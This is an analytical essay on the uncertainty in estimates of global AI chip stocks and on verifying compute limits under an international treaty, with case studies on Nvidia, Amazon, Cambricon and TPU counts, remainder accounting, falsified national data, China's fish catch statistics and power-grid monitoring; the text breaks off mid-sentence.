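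The estimated chip count for New Carlisle could explain the whole error. Amazon also said in its February results that Project Rainier had more than 500,000 chips, and Epoch notes that Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. With 500,000 chips there instead of 714,000, the same calculation gives 1.41 million. This explanation is uncertain because Amazon had planned to reach a million chips by the end of 2025 and may have repeated an old minimum. Anthropic could also have used a larger share of the chips than Epoch assumed.

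Both of Epoch's estimates depend on the same count of chips at these sites, and both were too high. An analyst who treated them as independent would have concluded that Amazon had about 2.2 million chips.

#### Morgan Stanley's forecast

Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year was closer. Amazon's total also includes chips from 2024, and a SemiAnalysis chart implies that TSMC made about a quarter as many in 2024 as in 2025. Adding a quarter of the forecast, or 275,000 chips, gives 1.375 million, which is within 2 percent of Amazon's total.

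Some of this accuracy was luck, because TSMC must have packaged more than 1.4 million chips for that many to have reached data centres by early February. The forecast was also one of several, and the best one is easy to pick out afterwards. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024 alone, while SemiAnalysis's chart implies about half a million, including older models. Morgan Stanley's forecast of Nvidia's wafer use for the same year was far above Epoch's figures, so one good forecast is little reason to trust the bank's others.

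#### What "landed" means

Amazon's figure is also ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch suggests allowing about 10 percent for these uncertainties, which is far too little to reconcile the figure with the estimate of 2.5 million.

A later disclosure is harder to use. With its first-quarter 2026 results, Amazon announced that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium. That implies at least 1.05 million Trainium chips, but Amazon did not state their generations. Epoch's timeline has about 1.1 million Trainium2 deliveries in 2025, which is consistent with this minimum, but so are many other timelines. Epoch had also already scaled its timeline to the 1.4 million figure.

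### Cambricon: an exact number that still needs a model

Cambricon publishes exact unit sales, but it doesn't say how many of the 117,436 units were data-centre chips and how many were small chips for other devices. Epoch's figure of about 110,000 data-centre chips is therefore itself an estimate.

Cambricon's reported growth rates imply that it made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943. Epoch assumes that all the units made that year were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, and that the other 13,901 units sold were small chips. Dividing 2024 small-chip revenue by 13,901 gives a price of about 471 yuan each. At that price, small-chip revenue for 2025 represents about 7,200 units.

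The assumption about 2024 is doubtful because the company's production figure covers all its products. Some of the 2024 production could have been small chips, and some of the 590s sold could have come from inventory. The effect on the 2025 count is modest. If the small chips had sold for half as much, there would have been twice as many of them, and the number of 590s would fall to about 103,000.

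IDC's figure of about 116,000 for 2025 looks accurate to within 1 percent, but IDC may have started from Cambricon's own report. Epoch also names Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and SemiAnalysis as supporting evidence but doesn't print their 2025 forecasts, so readers can't check them. For 2024, Epoch cites independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s. These match the production figure almost exactly, but the analysts may also have seen that figure first.

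Cambricon's next annual report will also allow a better test. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed for 500,000 units in 2026, and the report will show how far the actual number differs from that target and from any forecasts based on it.

### A TPU error that a unit count would have missed

On 29 January 2026, Epoch revised its estimates of Google's TPUs after experts commented on its assumptions. Epoch now assumes that production switches to each new generation faster and that Broadcom's profit margin is lower. Estimated computing capacity rose by 36 percent, while the estimated number of chips rose by only 5 percent and their total cost by 3 percent.

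The number of chips changed so little probably because the two revisions pulled in opposite directions. Newer TPUs cost more, so a given amount of spending buys fewer of them. Lower margins make every TPU cheaper, so the same spending buys more. Neither effect offsets the gain in computing power from replacing old chips with new ones. The average TPU in the revised model has about 29 percent more capacity than before:

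1.36 ÷ 1.053 ≈ 1.29

If Google had disclosed its total number of TPUs that month, the old and new versions would have matched it almost equally well. A model can therefore match a unit count even when its estimate of computing capacity is badly wrong. Testing the capacity estimate requires a count for each generation, or at least separate counts for old and new chips.

The revision also shows a shared error that isn't about price. The assumption that Google changed TPU generations slowly affected the estimates for several quarters and chips at once, so adding up more quarters of sales would not have averaged out the error.

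### Is the company's own number right?

Huang's figures come from a speech and a slide, not from audited accounts. If he rounded to the nearest million, Epoch's Hopper count could be anywhere from 4 percent too low to 23 percent too high.

The Blackwell figure is more precise because each package contains two dies, so a die count rounded to the nearest million gives the number of packages to the nearest half-million. The true number would be between 2.75 and 3.25 million, which makes Epoch's estimate 8 to 22 percent too low. Epoch argues that the head of a listed company would round down to be safe. If so, there were at least 3 million Blackwells, and Epoch's estimate is at least 15 percent too low.

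It is also unclear when the count began. Huang described the period as four quarters of production and then as three and a half. CRN wrote that Nvidia shipped the 6 million "so far this year", which would leave out the roughly 200,000 Blackwells that Epoch assigns to late 2024. On that reading, Epoch's comparable figure is 2.34 million and its error grows to 22 percent. CRN also printed the number of Hoppers as four billion, which is an obvious mistake, but a reader could easily copy the wrong period.

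It is also unclear which region Huang's numbers excluded. He first said that they left out "China and Asia" and then that they left out China. If he meant all of Asia, the comparable Epoch figures would be lower for both generations, which would reduce the Hopper error and increase the Blackwell error.

Reported sales can include orders that have not been delivered, as an earlier Nvidia figure seems to have done. In March 2025, Automotive Dive wrote that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwells that year to the four largest American cloud companies. Counted as packages, that is 1.8 million chips, worth about $67 billion at Epoch's B200 price. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue up to the end of January was only about $11 billion, so most of the 3.6 million must have been orders.

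Companies' forecasts are even less reliable. In late 2024, Intel expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025. It had already missed its $500 million Gaudi sales target for 2024, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. An analyst who used the forecast as the sales figure for 2025 would probably have counted far too many chips.

### How much a few cases can show

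It takes many cases to check whether 90% intervals are wide enough. Suppose an analyst's intervals really contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. Five independent tests would still all succeed with a probability of 17 percent:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

It would take nine successes in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. The table has two stated intervals, one for the Hopper price and one for the data-centre model. Both contain the disclosed value, but two successes are almost no evidence that the intervals are wide enough. Repeated tests of one company's chips add less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because they often share inputs.

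The failure on Trainium2 is more informative, because an error that large would have had only about a 2 percent chance if Epoch's usual factor of 1.5 had been right for that estimate. Estimates based on satellite images and guesses about customers' shares evidently need a wider range than a factor of 1.5. This doesn't show that the Nvidia ranges are too narrow, since they start from reported revenue.

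The Blackwell figures offer some evidence about shared errors. Epoch's methodology gives no interval for its total of 2.54 million, but its quarterly Blackwell ranges extend about 17 percent either way. The table shows what these ranges imply for the total, assuming that B200 sales were spread over four quarters and B300 sales over two.

| Errors across chips and quarters | 90% interval for Blackwells |
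|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4–2.7 million |
| Fully shared | 2.2–3.0 million |

Nvidia's 3 million is at the edge of the wider interval and far outside the narrower one. Even 2.75 million, the lowest number that rounds to Huang's figure, is above the narrower interval. An analyst who added up the quarters as if their errors were independent would have been too confident in an estimate that was too low. An error in a price assumption shared by every quarter would produce this pattern, but so would a mistake in splitting revenue between chip generations.

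The cases provide less evidence about errors shared between generations. If Epoch had set all its Nvidia prices too high by the same percentage, both counts would be too low. One was too high, but this isn't evidence against a common price error because Epoch had already used Huang's figure to choose its Hopper prices.

Better evidence could come from estimates that analysts publish now and leave unchanged. Nvidia expected to have sold 20 million GPUs from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, by the end of 2026. That is 10 million packages if Nvidia counts both generations by the die. In March 2026, Huang updated the outlook in dollars, to at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to NVIDIA's transcript (2026). A dollar figure can be used to test a revenue forecast but not a chip count. If Nvidia gives another total in chips, it will be a fair test of any count by generation that was already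 published with an interval and a stated rule for counting dies.

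## Chips left unexplained after subtraction

One way to look for hidden chips is to subtract those with known owners from the estimated total. The remainder is usually much smaller than either figure, but it includes the errors of both. Suppose a country has an estimated 100,000 chips, of which 95,000 have known owners, and each figure could be off by 5,000. If the errors are independent, the remainder is 5,000, give or take about 7,000, so inspectors can't tell whether any chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors have long done this kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium.

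### The variance of a difference

If the total T is too high by e_T and the known part K is too high by e_K, the remainder is too high by e_T − e_K. Squaring this and averaging gives the variance of the remainder:

u_R² = u_T² + u_K² − 2ρu_Tu_K

The formula for the variance of a sum adds the covariance term, whereas the formula for a difference subtracts it. An error that makes both estimates too high counts twice in their sum but mostly cancels in their difference. Positively correlated errors therefore make the remainder more certain, and the sum less certain, than independent errors would.

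### 20.2 million minus 15.7 million

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, apply this subtraction worldwide. Using Epoch AI's data, they start with 20.2 million frontier AI chips and subtract 15.7 million whose owners are known. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million are with other owners. They expect that much of the 4.5 million could also be traced, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", and treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They give no margin of error for the totals and no calculation for reducing 4.5 million to one million.

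The paper's figures are in H100-equivalents, although it calls them chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, so China can't have only 1.12 million chips. As H100-equivalents, 1.12 million would be 5.5 percent of the world total of 20.2 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of computing power at just over 5 percent. The 15.7 million figure is also consistent with H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre companies, or hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), own 71 percent of the world's capacity, which is 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding SpaceXAI and CoreWeave brings that to 15.7 million.

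H100-equivalents are the right unit for measuring a hidden cluster's computing power, but inspectors who count machines need the number of chips. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B200s or about 3 million A100s.

The table shows how uncertain the 4.5 million would be, assuming each of the two totals is uncertain by 10 percent.

| Correlation between the two errors | Uncertainty of the remainder | 90% interval |
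|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 million | 0.3–8.7 million |
| 0.5 | 1.8 million | 1.5–7.5 million |
| 0.8 | 1.2 million | 2.5–6.5 million |
| 0.95 | 0.7 million | 3.3–5.7 million |

If the errors are independent, the remainder is uncertain by 57 percent, even though each total is uncertain by only 10 percent. A positive correlation between the errors reduces the uncertainty in the remainder, whereas it would increase the uncertainty in a sum of two figures of these sizes, from 2.6 million at a correlation of 0 to 3.5 million at 0.95.

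### Holdings calculated as shares of the total

The errors in these two totals are highly correlated, because Epoch AI calculates most owners' holdings from its sales estimates. It assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Huawei chip to China. If Epoch lowers its Trainium count, the world total and Amazon's holdings fall by the same amount, so the remainder stays the same.

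For Nvidia chips, Epoch multiplies total sales by an assumed share for each hyperscaler. Together the five own about 60 percent of Nvidia's capacity. Epoch estimates the holdings of SpaceXAI and CoreWeave from their data centres, and official Chinese purchases mostly from Nvidia's revenue. A rough reconstruction, in millions of H100-equivalents, is:

13 − (60% × 13) − 0.55 (SpaceXAI) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 0.4 (China) = 3.4

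This almost matches the 3.36 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list under other owners, so their figure depends heavily on the 60 percent share. Each percentage point equals 130,000 H100-equivalents, so a share of 55 percent would add 650,000 to the remainder and a share of 65 percent would subtract the same amount.

Estimating the hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's revenue takes a lot of judgement. In several quarters, Nvidia told investors that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes that this phrase excludes Meta, so it puts the share of all five hyperscalers closer to 60 percent. To divide the revenue among companies, it started with estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13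 percent because Meta's spending had grown so fast. Epoch also assumes that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip than other customers, so it raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. That adjustment alone reduces the remainder by roughly 230,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose the Nvidia total and the total for all other chips are each uncertain by 10 percent, and the hyperscalers' share by 3 percentage points. The errors in the world total and in the known part then have a correlation of about 0.9, and the remainder is uncertain by about 650,000.

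That precision does not help find hidden chips. Epoch's method would produce a remainder of about 3.4 million even if every chip in the world were in a declared data centre, because the listed owners' assumed holdings add up to less than total sales. If smugglers bought another 500,000 chips from Nvidia's smaller customers, the remainder would not change. The remainder would become separate evidence only if someone counted the owners' chips without using the sales total, for example from the owners' inventories.

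### The "Other" row in the component data

The "Other" row in Epoch AI's component model is the estimated supply of a component minus the estimated demand from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that this remainder was $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion supply of HBM in the last quarter of 2024, or about 36 percent.

Epoch links this to Chinese companies that stockpiled memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month. If most of them held 16 gigabytes, they were worth:

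7 million × 16 GB × $12 to $15 per GB ≈ $1.3 to $1.7 billion

That is between half and two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter, after the controls took effect, the "Other" row fell to 15 percent of supply, or $940 million.

Stockpiling is plausible, but the export estimate is better evidence for it than the remainder is. By Epoch's figures, the four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so about a third was left over even before the December rush. The remainder is also sensitive to the supply estimate. If supply in that quarter was 10 percent lower than Epoch estimates, the remainder falls by 28 percent, to $1.9 billion.

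The HBM remainder for 2025 was about $3.5 billion. If its error is roughly normal, the 5 percent chance mentioned earlier that demand exceeded supply implies a standard deviation of about $2.1 billion, or 60 percent of the remainder. Some memory probably went to other buyers, but the amount is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls this remainder a "directional residual" and trusts the annual figures more than the quarterly ones, which depend on when companies used the components.

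### What a remainder can consist of

**Hidden chips** are the most worrying possibility. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be part of the 3.36 million remainder, since Epoch assumes that none of them came from the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI or CoreWeave. But Epoch made that estimate by studying smuggling cases and dealers, not by subtraction. The remainder would not include chips missing from the sales total, whether because a secret factory made them or because someone falsified the total.

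Untracked buyers probably account for most of the unexplained chips. Epoch AI's list of them includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own AI systems, and scientific laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, which would be roughly a million H100-equivalents, though many of these projects belong to the same smaller cloud companies. Tesla has disclosed another 120,000.

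Some chips are missing from both sides of the subtraction. Epoch AI doesn't count chips from several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras, and thinks these chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's capacity in total. That could still be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents.

**Timing** can produce a gap as large as the whole remainder. Epoch AI estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Subtracting running chips from sold ones would therefore leave 4 to 8 million unexplained, even if nobody had hidden any. Subtracting sales from production would also leave a gap, because Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

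Model error can be as large as the quantity inspectors are looking for. Double-counting of Oracle's chips, which Epoch AI later corrected, had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "Other" owners. That is 30 percent of the 3.36 million, and about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

Repeating the balance would help distinguish these explanations. If production stopped, gaps caused by installation delays would close within a few quarters, while hidden chips would stay missing. Untracked buyers could be asked for purchase records, and outside researchers could check the model for mistakes by rebuilding it.

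### How large a hidden stock could a balance detect?

If every owner declares its chips and inspectors count them perfectly, the remainder should be zero, and its only uncertainty comes from the estimate of how many chips exist. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when the remainder exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. A hidden stock of that size would set off the alarm half the time, and one twice as large would do so 95 percent of the time. The table applies this rule to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

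| Uncertainty of the total | Alarm threshold | Hidden stock detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 million | 6.6 million |
| 5% | 1.6 million | 3.3 million |
| 2% | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 0.3 million | 0.7 million |

Inspectors would need to know the total number of chips to within about 1.5 percent to reliably detect a million hidden ones. Current estimates are far less accurate.

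The estimate of a million unexplained chips in *How to Catch a GPU* is therefore not a safe upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A limit should come from the top of a range and allow for chips that the total leaves out. But the unexplained chips are unlikely to all be in one place, so the largest hidden cluster could have far fewer than a million.

Enforcing a treaty may require finding far smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten review one proposal to monitor anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s. They judge that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. They also warn that a determined government might hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

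If someone divided a million H100-equivalents among a thousand ordinary-looking buildings, satellites would probably miss them, but a sufficiently accurate balance would detect them. Neither a balance nor ownership data can show where the chips are, though. Epoch has identified the facilities for only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

Balances work much better for a single company with good records. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in Epoch's smuggling estimate, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. If each count were independently off by 2 percent, the difference of 50,000 would be uncertain by only about 3,200. The gap would clearly be too large to be a counting error, but that alone wouldn't show that the missing chips went to China.

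### Undercounts and deep cuts

A small undercount matters much more when an agreement requires deep cuts. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents, but estimators miss 5 percent, or 50,000. The country agrees to a cap and secretly keeps those 50,000 in addition to the chips the cap allows.

| Agreed cut | Allowed stock | Actual stock | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 550,000 | 10% |
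| 90% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 60,000 | 500% |

After a 90 percent cut, a third of the country's remaining chips would be outside the agreement. If the agreement instead required the country to give up 90 percent of its declared chips, it would keep 95,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones, 45 percent more than intended. To keep the excess below a tenth of the allowed stock, the estimators could miss no more than 1 percent of the original total.

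Current estimates for China are much less certain than that. Suppose an agreement removed 90 percent of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China, while a further 660,000 that Epoch thinks were smuggled stayed hidden. China would keep about 772,000, more than four times the 178,000 it would keep if the cut also covered the smuggled chips. Across Epoch's 90% interval for smuggling, China would keep between about three and six times the intended amount.

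## When a treaty party controls the data

An agreement that limited AI chips would give governments a reason to falsify the records that estimates depend on. Nearly all the errors described so far were accidents, such as an outdated wafer forecast or a price that was too high. But a government could deliberately change a figure at its source, making every estimate that used it wrong in the same direction. Engineers call a single fault that disables several supposedly separate systems a common-mode failure, so this kind of deliberate distortion is an adversarial common-mode error.

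### Three estimates from one false figure

Suppose a country made 1.5 million AI chips last year but reports only 1 million. Three analysts start from the reported figure. One subtracts 2 percent for chips that failed in testing, another subtracts 1 percent for exports, and the third adds 3 percent for chips left over from the year before. Their estimates are 980,000, 990,000 and 1,030,000, which are all within 3 percent of their average but 31 to 35 percent too low.

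Using different methods wouldn't necessarily expose the false total. If the government had adjusted its companies' revenue, packaging and memory records to match it, estimates based on the three sets of records would agree just as closely.

Assuming a higher correlation doesn't solve the problem either, because correlation describes errors that could go either way, and here the party that controls the data chose the direction. Suppose each analyst states an uncertainty of 10 percent. Even with a correlation of 1, the uncertainty of the average is only 10 percent, and its 90% interval runs from about 850,000 to 1.18 million. The true number is four standard deviations above the central estimate, which should happen by chance only about once in 40,000 times.

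The analysts could raise their stated uncertainty to 25 percent, which would barely bring 1.5 million inside the interval. But this would also lower the bottom of the interval to 670,000, even though a government that wants to hide chips has no reason to report too many. Inspectors also couldn't object to a figure inside the wider range, so a government that knew the range would have more room to misstate its stock. Covariance intersection offers no protection, because its guarantee requires an honest error estimate for each input.

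Whether a country is likely to overstate or understate its chip stock depends on the terms of the treaty. Under a fixed cap, a country gains by understating its stock. If the treaty requires every country to halve its declared stock, a country with 1 million chips that declares 1.2 million can keep 600,000 instead of 500,000. Analysts therefore need to know the terms before they decide which end of a range to distrust.

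### Who holds the records

Companies in a few countries hold most of the records that a chip count would need.

| Records | Main companies | Country or territory |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, guidance and inventory of the largest chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Advanced logic wafers and CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
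| HBM | Micron | United States |
| Machines that print the most advanced logic dies | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chinese logic dies, AI chips and memory | SMIC, Huawei, Cambricon, CXMT | China |

Some of these companies have hardly any competitors. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines.

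Making and selling an Nvidia chip creates records in several countries. American accounts show the revenue, TSMC has records of how many wafers it processed, and the memory makers have records of how much HBM they shipped. Inspectors with access to all of these records could compare them, but public estimators can't because TSMC's packaging records are private.

If SMIC, CXMT and Huawei make a chip entirely inside China, all the production records are in one country. Many of Huawei's existing chips left records abroad because they contain TSMC dies or foreign memory. As China replaces those parts with its own, outsiders will have fewer records to compare.

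Each side has reasons to doubt the other. American officials can point to Huawei's secrecy about its output, the TSMC dies it obtained despite export controls, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Chinese officials can point out that the estimate for most of the world's stock depends on one American company's accounts. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, so China might not regard their companies' records as neutral.

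### What treaty proposals ask for

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat verification. They recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to find secret data centres. Inspectors would locate the chips once, then use security cameras or mechanisms inside the chips to keep them under monitoring.

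The first count of chips could come from owners' reports, backed by inspections, or from monitoring the factories. The choice matters a great deal if a government is willing to lie, because inspectors who check an owner's list can confirm that the listed chips exist but won't notice any that were left off. Factory inspectors can count chips before anyone declares them, but not chips that shipped before the inspectors arrived.

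Older chips would remain a problem for years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would monitor every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, in response to the objection that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock.

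Scher and colleagues also expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they don't rely on voluntary declarations. They would combine supply-chain tracking and mandatory reports with intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which either party can demand at a site it suspects. The draft also supports separate verification by the United States and China.

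The notes to the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication and all later stages, including packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then check whether the numbers of dies, memory stacks and finished chips are consistent. A false figure at one stage would conflict with the others unless the same party controlled all the figures.

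Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their design around six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their goals include finding hidden data centres as well as checking declared ones. They also recognise that a country may not trust a chip's supplier to build its security features honestly.

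The six layers may be less independent than they look against a determined government. According to Baker and colleagues, the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie. A small, loyal team could defeat both. The technical layers would also share an error if they all started from the same false list of chips. Multiplying the six layers' chances of failure, as if they were independent, would therefore underestimate the chance that the whole system fails.

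### China's fish catch

Governments have misreported other quantities that matter to the whole world. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the only global statistics on fishery catches, mostly from figures that governments send it. In November 2001 Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, fisheries scientists at the University of British Columbia, argued in *Nature* that exaggerated Chinese catch figures had hidden a decline in the world's fisheries.

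Watson and Pauly compared the reported catches with what each part of the ocean could be expected to produce:

1. They divided the ocean into about 176,000 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and estimated how much of the reported catch came from each.
2. They fitted an equation that predicted the catch in a cell from its depth, surface temperature, plant growth and similar factors.
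3. They looked for places where the reported catch was far from the prediction.
4. They replaced the reported figures with the predictions and recalculated the world trend.

Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* explains that the equation worked reasonably well for most of the world, but its predictions near China were far below the reported catches. For 1999 it predicted 5.5 million tonnes, while China reported 10.1 million, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. Chinese waters cover about 1 percent of the ocean's surface but accounted for 40 percent of the gap between reported and corrected world catches. *The Marine Fisheries of China*, a background report by Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), noted that if the official figures were right, China's coastal waters would be nearly as productive as those off Peru, where deep, nutrient-rich water rises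 to the surface.

Correcting China's figures reversed the trend in the world's fish catch. The official figures showed the catch rising by 330,000 tons a year since 1988, but the corrected ones showed it falling by 360,000, according to the New York Times' *Study says bad data by China inflated global fishing yields* (2006). The difference of 690,000 tons a year is less than 1 percent of a world catch of roughly 80 million tons. A shared error that stays at the same percentage doesn't affect the growth rate, but China's exaggeration apparently grew every year, so it distorted the growth rate as well as the total.

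Local officials had a motive to exaggerate because their promotions depended partly on increases in output. A Chinese official named Yang denied this and said fishing was too small a part of the economy to give anyone an incentive. The Associated Press (2001) pointed out that a spokesman for Yang's own ministry had confirmed the promotion policy a month earlier.

#### How strong was the evidence?

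FAO had already found signs of the problem in separate data. In *Fishery Statistics*, its reply to the study, FAO explained that the fish supply implied by China's production and trade figures had begun to diverge around 1996 from the consumption households reported in surveys. China had also cut its meat production figures by about 25 percent after an agricultural census in 1997. FAO pressed for corrections to the fish figures for more than six years and met "strong denial and political opposition" from the Ministry of Agriculture.

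FAO accepted the ocean model as further evidence of a likely problem but disputed the global conclusions. It objected to a steeper estimate of the decline, 660,000 tonnes a year, which excludes Peruvian anchoveta because catches of that fish fluctuate so much. FAO also argued that the false figures had not hidden overfishing, because its warnings relied mainly on direct assessments of fish stocks. It had begun to publish most analyses separately for China and the rest of the world, a sensible way to present any total when one contributor's data are in doubt.

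Later researchers questioned the model because it didn't include fishing effort, and China has the world's most powerful fishing fleet. Szuwalski, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China*, argue that the apparent excess could reflect intense fishing rather than false reports. Such fishing can also increase the total catch by removing large predators, which leaves more small fish to catch. Szuwalski, Burgess and colleagues (2017), in *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China*, found that a model based on this idea reproduced the reported catches in the East China Sea well. But they fitted the model to those same reported catches, and they acknowledge that a good fit doesn't prove the data accurate.

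After a census in 2006, China cut its estimate of marine catches by 13.3 percent, according to FAO's *Trends in fisheries and aquaculture*. The ocean model had implied a cut of about 46 percent for 1999, although the two percentages cover different years and possibly different waters. The revision supports the claim that China had over-reported, but it doesn't establish by how much, because the new figure also came from the Chinese government.

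Some of the later data aren't independent either. Researchers who reconstructed China's past catches scaled down the official figures using the ratio from Watson and Pauly's model. If that model overestimated how much China over-reported its catches, the researchers scaled the figures down too far.

China's fishing data also seem to contain errors in opposite directions. Official figures put China's overseas catch at about 368,000 tons a year between 2000 and 2011, while a team led by Pauly estimated 4.6 million, according to Scientific American's *China Estimated to Dramatically Underreport Its Overseas Fishing Catch*. If an analyst had concluded from the coastal figures that China over-reports, and had lowered all its catch figures to compensate, the overseas estimate would have become less accurate.

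Misreporting was easier to detect in the fisheries case than it would be in a treaty violation, in one respect. Officials who inflated catches to meet local targets probably weren't trying to defeat a model of ocean productivity, whereas a government hiding AI chips would know which checks to expect.

### Putting a limit on the lie

Analysts who can't give a probability that a government is lying can still ask how large the lie could be. Suppose a country's declaration of its chip stock has an ordinary error of 5 percent plus a deliberate bias of up to 30 percent. Inspectors also have an estimate from physical evidence, which is uncertain by 20 percent but can't be influenced by the country.

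The usual formula for independent errors ignores the possible bias and gives the declaration nearly all the weight. To allow for the bias, inspectors can add its square to the variance of the declaration and choose the weight that makes the worst case as good as possible:

weight of declaration = 20² ÷ (5² + 30² + 20²) ≈ 0.30

| Treatment of the possible bias | Weight of the declaration | Stated uncertainty | Typical error if the bias is 30% |
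|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.94 | 5% | 29% |
| Limited to 30% | 0.30 | 17% | 17% |

The physical estimate gets most of the weight even though its ordinary error is four times as large. Averaging several declarations from the same government wouldn't reduce the 30 percent, because the government could bias them all in the same direction.

The result is only as reliable as the limit. A limit based on outsiders' measurements of the size of a country's factories has an error separate from the error in the declaration. A limit based on the accuracy of the country's past figures is much weaker, because the country may have had no reason to lie before it signed the treaty.

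### Records kept by opposed parties

Two parties with opposite interests are unlikely to misstate a number in the same direction. Suppose China declares 1 million chips under a cap, while the United States estimates China's stock at 1.6 million. If China could only have understated the number and the United States could only have overstated it, the true number is between the two. These bounds give no reason to favor the average of 1.3 million, so analysts should report the whole range.

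Trade records work similarly because the exporting and importing countries each keep their own. This is why the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records of server shipments is useful evidence about smuggling.

It isn't always obvious which estimate a party would prefer, though. The US Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was the lowest of the published figures. Officials may prefer a low figure if they are defending existing export controls, or a high one if they want tighter controls. Opposed parties can also rely on the same source, and then their agreement doesn't confirm the estimate.

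### Inspections, images and power use

A government can alter its chip records more easily than the amount of electricity its chips need. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. A site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites can readily detect it.

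Grid operators can find smaller loads with an energy balance. Apart from small losses, the power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power leaving it. If the upstream meter reads 930 kilowatts and the customers' meters add up to 900, about 30 kilowatts are going somewhere else. This estimate is also a remainder, but it can be far more precise than the one for chips. Parshall found that two meters on a university campus agreed to within 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy.

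BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used balances of this kind to look for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared data from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimated that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s.

BC Hydro owned the meters and wanted to catch electricity thieves. If a government is hiding chips and also controls the electricity company, the grid data and the chip declaration come from the same party. Inspectors would then need to install their own meters or seal the existing ones. Satellite images taken by another country don't have this problem, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to their six layers because such images are less robust.

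Estimates based on power can still share an error in the assumed watts per chip, as Epoch AI's CoreWeave estimate and the check on that estimate did. But a treaty party can't change that error from year to year to its advantage.

### Random audits

Random checks are useful against someone who knows the rules, because knowing the rules doesn't reveal which items inspectors will choose. If a fraction f of the entries on a list are false and inspectors check n of them at random, then:

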